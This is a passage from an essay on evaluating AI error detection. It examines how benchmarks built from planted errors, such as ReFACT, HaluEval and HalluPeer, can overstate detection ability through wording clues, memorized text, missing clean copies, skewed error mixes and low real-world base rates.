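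A model's writing style may also give away an error when the model has been told to write something false. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues that this makes tests like HaluEval too easy. For comparison, Marín had a person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory, in fields such as medicine, finance and programming. The detection method converted each question and answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and guessed that the answer closer to the question was correct. This worked for 88% to 97% of a sample of HaluEval's pairs, depending on the program that did the conversion, but for only 69% to 78% of the pairs with a human-made error.

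The instruction to write falsehoods can't be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also told to write false answers to the 212 questions, and the method was right for 73% to 76% of those, about the same as for the human errors. A simpler explanation is that an early version of ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers, and they are much less like the correct answers than Sonnet's are. Whatever the reason, a method that never checks a fact scored as high as 97% on HaluEval.

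ReFACT has less of this problem because an altered answer keeps nearly all of the original wording. But a sentence that Gemma has rewritten might still stand out in a casual Reddit post, for instance by being the only one without a typo. Including harmless edits, as SummEdits does, would control for this. Gemma could make them by paraphrasing a sentence in other answers without changing its meaning.

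### Clues in the phrase and in its surroundings

A model can spot some swaps without seeing the sentence. Given only "mirror neurons" and "echo neurons", it can tell which phrase was in the original answer, but with "your DNA" and "your RNA" it would have to guess. Showing models only the phrases would help identify the swaps that mainly test familiarity with terms.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (*SciCustom*, 2026) used this kind of check on multiple-choice science questions whose wrong options were written by a language model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the options and a simplified question but withheld the scientific context. Its accuracy fell to 22%, which they describe as close to random guessing, so the options gave few clues to the correct answer. The check does not test whether the wrong options are actually wrong. Three master's students reviewed 50 of the chemistry questions and gave them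 an average correctness score of 0.92, where 1 means no faults found.

The rest of the text can also expose an error, which is why Wang and colleagues wanted altered answers to be free of contradictions. Abram (2026) points out in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* that a program can find a randomly flipped sign in a physics paper by checking the algebra, without understanding the physics. Abram recommends inserting errors that are consistent with the rest of the paper but physically wrong, such as a formula applied where it doesn't hold.

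For example, someone could alter a paper about electrons moving at 90% of the speed of light so that it uses the everyday formula for kinetic energy:

½mv² = ½ × 0.9² × mc² ≈ 0.41mc².

The correct value at that speed comes from relativity:

(1/√(1 − 0.9²) − 1)mc² ≈ 1.29mc².

If every later step uses the smaller number, the algebra is correct, and a reader has to know that the formula fails at high speeds to catch the error.

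Testers can check whether a model is using its knowledge or comparing sentences by showing it the altered sentence with and without the sentences around it. If its score drops a lot without them, that suggests it was comparing. This check is fair only for sentences that make sense alone. Comparing is a problem if the test is meant to measure scientific knowledge, but not if the model will be used to review papers, where noticing contradictions is useful.

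### Remembering the original

A model may also prefer the true version because that text was in its training data. This could easily be the case for some of ReFACT's answers, which come from Reddit, a common source of training data. A model that memorized the phrase "your DNA" from the post could reject "your RNA" without having learned what either molecule does.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test that pairs the abstract of a neuroscience paper with a version whose results are altered. On average, models picked the original 81% of the time and human experts 63%. To check whether the models had memorized the abstracts, the researchers compared how predictable each model found a text with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Text that is hard to compress but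 very predictable to the model has probably been memorized. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't.

This measure is designed to detect memory of the exact wording. A model could also have learned a paper's result from a news story or a talk. Using only papers published after the model's training ended, as Zubeldia and colleagues did, is a stronger control, but Abram lists some complications:

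- Information about a paper can be spread across Reddit posts, lecture slides and transcripts of talks.
- A model with web access can look the paper up during the test, so the testers may have to restrict its access or mask details that identify the paper.
- Papers from different months may differ in subject and difficulty, so a change in scores between them may have nothing to do with the model.

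For ReFACT, new papers would also change what the test measures, because a model can't have learned a result published after its training. New explanations of old facts would work better. A model can't have memorized a newly written account of how cells copy DNA, but it should already have learned the biology.

The correction scores suggest that memorization didn't help much in the original experiment. A correction has to match the original phrase exactly, so a model that had memorized the post would have a big advantage over one that had only learned the science. Yet GPT-4o restored only 28% of the phrases. This is less certain for newer models, because ReFACT is now public, with its errors marked.

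### Knowing that there is an error

ReFACT's localization prompt states that the answer contains an error, so a model can choose the phrase it rates least likely to be correct, even if it would have accepted that phrase without that information. Reviewing a text for correctness is harder because the model also has to decide whether there is an error.

The control is to include clean copies and let the model decide which texts contain errors. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *HalluPeer* with human-written reviews of machine learning papers. They used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to alter some of the reviews so that they misreported the paper under review. GPT-5.2 flagged 89% of the altered reviews, but its precision was only 0.55, which implies that it also flagged about 73% of the unaltered ones.

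In the same test, Llama 3.3 70B flagged far fewer reviews: 22% of the altered ones and about 8% of the untouched ones. But on ReFACT, it rejected more than half of the true answers. How readily a model flags errors evidently varies with the task and the prompt, so every test needs its own unaltered texts for comparison.

### Different kinds of error, in different proportions

Even a test without shortcuts measures how well a model finds the errors in that test. Belikova and Rykov express this by defining a detector's score as an average over the particular collection of texts and errors on which someone tests it. If we consider only the kinds of error, the share that a detector catches is

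w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ,

where each w is the share of errors that are of one kind and d is the detector's success rate on that kind.

Suppose that a detector catches 90% of negations and 50% of key-phrase swaps. In a test with equal numbers of each, it scores 70%. But imagine that in real articles only 5% of errors are like the negations and 35% are like the swaps, while the other 60% are of a kind that the test leaves out, such as exaggerated conclusions. The detector would catch

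0.05 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.50 + 0.60 × d = 0.22 + 0.60d.

This could be anything from 22% to 82%, depending on d, which nobody has measured. Researchers can correct for the wrong proportions if they know how common each kind of error is, but not for a kind that is missing.

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) compared the simple planted errors commonly used to train detectors with errors that summarizing programs had actually made. The planted errors did not reflect the natural ones in XSum, a collection whose one-sentence summaries reword the article freely. Detectors trained on errors that people had marked in real summaries performed better. FactCC's success with rule-made errors therefore doesn't carry over to every kind of summary.

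Natural errors may also be harder to find than planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a test built from 91 errors in 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 did best, but it found only 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. These errors had already got past the papers' authors and usually their reviewers, which planted errors don't have to do.

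Recent systems have caught about 70% of the errors planted in papers. But the models, papers and scoring rules all differed from SPOT's, so the gap between the results doesn't show how much harder natural errors are to catch. A fair comparison would run the same model on planted and natural errors in similar texts.

### When the planted errors match but the skill does not transfer

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. To teach small models to notice and fix their own mistakes, they trained them on worked solutions to four-digit multiplication problems and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They planted one to four errors in 20% of the solutions and followed each error with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

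The researchers then gave the models partial solutions that ended in an error. Some of the errors were planted. Others were natural, made by a version of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions. The models recognized natural errors less often:

| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
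| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognizing an error often didn't lead to fixing it. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the planted errors in multiplication but only 40% of the natural ones. In a quarter of its failures to correct natural errors, it repeated the mistake. Training on planted errors raised the models' accuracy on whole multiplication problems by less than 5 percentage points. On Sudoku, two of the three models improved by about 10 points and the third did not improve.

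In multiplication, the method for planting errors could reproduce nearly all of the models' own mistakes. When Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 planted versions of a step where a model had gone wrong, at least one version matched the model's mistake exactly in 95% to 99% of cases. They didn't report the same check for Sudoku, so a mismatch between planted and real errors could still explain part of the largest drop.

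They attribute the failure to context. A planted error can fall on any step, including many the model would have got right, whereas a natural error falls where the model's own calculation goes wrong. The model is then likely to go wrong again when it checks that step. If this is right, planted errors are especially misleading about whether models can check their own work. A model that can tell DNA from RNA may well catch "your RNA" in someone else's answer, but it would seldom write that mistake itself. Its own mistakes are more likely to concern facts it hasn't learned.

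The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and worked on toy problems, and the study was about training rather than testing. Larger models may be better at checking steps they got wrong. The result is also weaker evidence about models that check text by people or other models, because the mistakes in that text aren't necessarily ones the checker tends to miss.

### Twenty real errors in 1,161 reviews

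HalluPeer provides the best evidence that training on planted errors can help with natural ones. Qwen3-32B planted the errors by following instructions for 205 narrow types, such as replacing the year of a citation. It then checked that each new sentence differed in meaning from the old one. As with ReFACT's swaps, this doesn't guarantee that the new sentence is false. Lin and colleagues trained several detectors, including a copy of Qwen3-32B, on the results.

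Lin and colleagues tested this copy on errors planted by two other models, Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Its F1 on whole reviews from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, went from 0.90 to 0.88 with Mistral's errors and to 0.92 with Llama's. They conclude that the detector recognizes conflicts of meaning and doesn't just exploit quirks of wording. The result makes it unlikely that the detector relied on Qwen's style. But the other models followed the same instructions and used the same types of error, so their errors may contain some of the same clues.

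For a test with natural errors, two experts read 1,161 NeurIPS reviews alongside the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found errors in 20 of the reviews. The detectors had been trained only on errors planted in reviews from another conference, ICLR.

| Model | Reviews with an error flagged (of 20) | Other reviews flagged (of 1,141) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 | 252 |
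| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on planted errors | 16 | 264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 |

The trained Qwen3-32B found all 20 errors, but so did GPT-OSS-120B without that training. Training mainly reduced false alarms. Qwen3-32B's false-alarm rate fell from 29.5% to 22.1%, while the number of errors it found rose by only one. The detection rates are uncertain because there were so few errors. A detector that finds 20 out of 20 could have a true detection rate as low as 83%.

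The false-alarm rate was higher than in the test with planted errors. In that test, the same detector, again trained on ICLR, flagged about 13% of HalluPeer's unaltered NeurIPS reviews. One possible reason for the difference is that Lin and colleagues built HalluPeer only from reviews that agreed with the conference's final assessment of the paper. Ordinary reviews are more varied and may contain more odd but legitimate remarks.

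A rate of 22.1% matters a great deal because real errors are rare. If a share π of reviews contain an error, and a detector flags a share h of those and a share f of the others, then the share of its flags that are right is

πh / (πh + (1 − π)f).

In this sample, that is 20/272, or about 7%. Someone using the detector would have to read nearly 14 flagged reviews to find one with an error. The same formula shows how the result depends on how common errors are, if the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same:

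| Reviews that contain an error | Qwen3-32B's flags that are right | Claude Opus 4.7's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 33% | 97% |
| 1.7%, as in this sample | 7% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 24% |

The first row corresponds to a test like ReFACT, in which half the answers are false. A detector can do very well on such a test and still be wrong most of the time in use. Lin and colleagues suggest using their detector as a first filter that reduces 1,161 reviews to 272 for a person or a stronger model to check. But Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 20 reviews, and 17 of them had an error.

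Real errors that the experts missed probably aren't the main explanation for the false alarms, though they could account for some. In a separate study, Lin and colleagues ran a detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and had experts inspect 200 of the passages it flagged. The experts confirmed only 11 errors, or 5.5%. Some of the other passages did contain unsupported claims, but the reviewers were repeating them from the papers.

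Several of the 11 look much like planted errors. One reviewer wrote that a paper used the language model Phi-3 when it actually used Phi-2. Another thought a method was meant to minimize a quantity that it maximizes, and a third called a lower bound an upper bound. So people do make mistakes like "your RNA". But these examples can't show how common such mistakes are, because the detector that picked them out had learned to recognize errors from planted ones.

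Unlike ReFACT's models, HalluPeer's detectors also had at least part of the reviewed paper to check against. Nobody seems to have tested whether models that do well on ReFACT's planted errors also catch the mistakes that people make on r/AskScience.
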